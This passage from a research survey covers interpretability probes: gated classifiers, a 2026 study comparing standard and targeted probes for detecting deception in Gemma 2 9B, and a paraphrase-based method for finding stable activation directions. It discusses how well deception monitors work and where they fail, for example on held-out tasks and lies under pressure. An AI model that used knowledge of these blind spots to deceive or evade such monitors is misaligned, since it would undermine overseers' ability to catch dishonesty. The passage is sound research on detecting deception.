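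Performance fell slightly at 128 groups, and Ye and colleagues suspect there were too few examples to train so many. They also prove a bound on the error of the best possible score of this form. The bound shrinks like K^(−1/d), where K is the number of groups and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 4,096, as in this model, halving the bound takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times as many groups, so the theorem can't explain why 64 groups work well.

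The gate is also valid only in a limited region, and on new data it may choose the wrong probe. Azizian and colleagues found that a gated classifier did no better than a linear probe on a task left out of training. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) estimated how much choosing the probe well could improve deception detection. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Some pairs targeted a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

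| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row is a ceiling, not a usable method, because choosing the probe required labels from the test data. It is also somewhat too high, because even if all 23 probes were equally good, the highest of their noisy scores would average about 1.9 standard errors above their true value. Chance is less likely to explain the largest gain. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, and a probe trained on instructions about that kind of lie scored 0.697. In tests on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the standard one when the kind of deception was known in advance.

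Even a perfect choice among these probes would fall far short of the probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained directly on each dataset, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain directions that none of the ready-made probes capture, and a gate can only select from the probes it is given.

### Directions that agree across paraphrases

Another approach is to keep only the directions that different contexts already share. In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Peng Wang (2026) do this with pairs of paraphrases, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower". They treat each pair as local evidence that two activations should match, and describe the whole collection with a sheaf.

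In its simplest form, the method reduces to ordinary statistics. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, after reducing them to the 128 dimensions in which they vary most. The matrix

M = (1/N) Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

then gives the mean squared difference between paraphrases along any direction v of length 1, as vᵀMv. Grant and Wang keep the 20 directions with the smallest values.

A direction could be stable across paraphrases just because it carries no information, so they tested whether the 20 directions still identify facts. The task was to match a sentence to the right fact among others about the same relation, for example telling Paris and France from Berlin and Germany. Across eight models, the 20 directions averaged 81.6% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for the whole activation and 51.2% for 20 random directions. The paper presents the 17.1-point gain as an improvement over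 LEACE, the concept-erasure method, although LEACE removed only one direction here and had the same accuracy as the whole activation in every model.

Requiring all paraphrases of a fact to agree, instead of only pairs of them, raised accuracy by another 6.5 points on average. Linking the paraphrases in a closed loop improved accuracy almost no more than linking them in a line, so the gain came from the additional paraphrases.

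The discarded directions also affect the models' output. Grant and Wang set to zero the coordinates that differ most between paraphrases, and compared the effect with zeroing control coordinates. In nine models, the output changed 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as it did with the controls. The controls had only 13% to 53% of the total variability of the coordinates they were compared with, so part of this ratio reflects the larger change made to the activations. Still, a probe restricted to the stable directions would ignore coordinates that strongly affect the output.

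The method doesn't join existing probes, and matching facts is a different task from detecting a concept such as truth. Negation changes a sentence's meaning, so a probe that agrees across paraphrases can still invert when someone adds "not". Grant and Wang also looked for gluing failures by checking whether local comparisons around a loop of related sentences lead back to the starting point without a mismatch. The mismatches were no larger or smaller than expected from randomly shuffled paraphrases.
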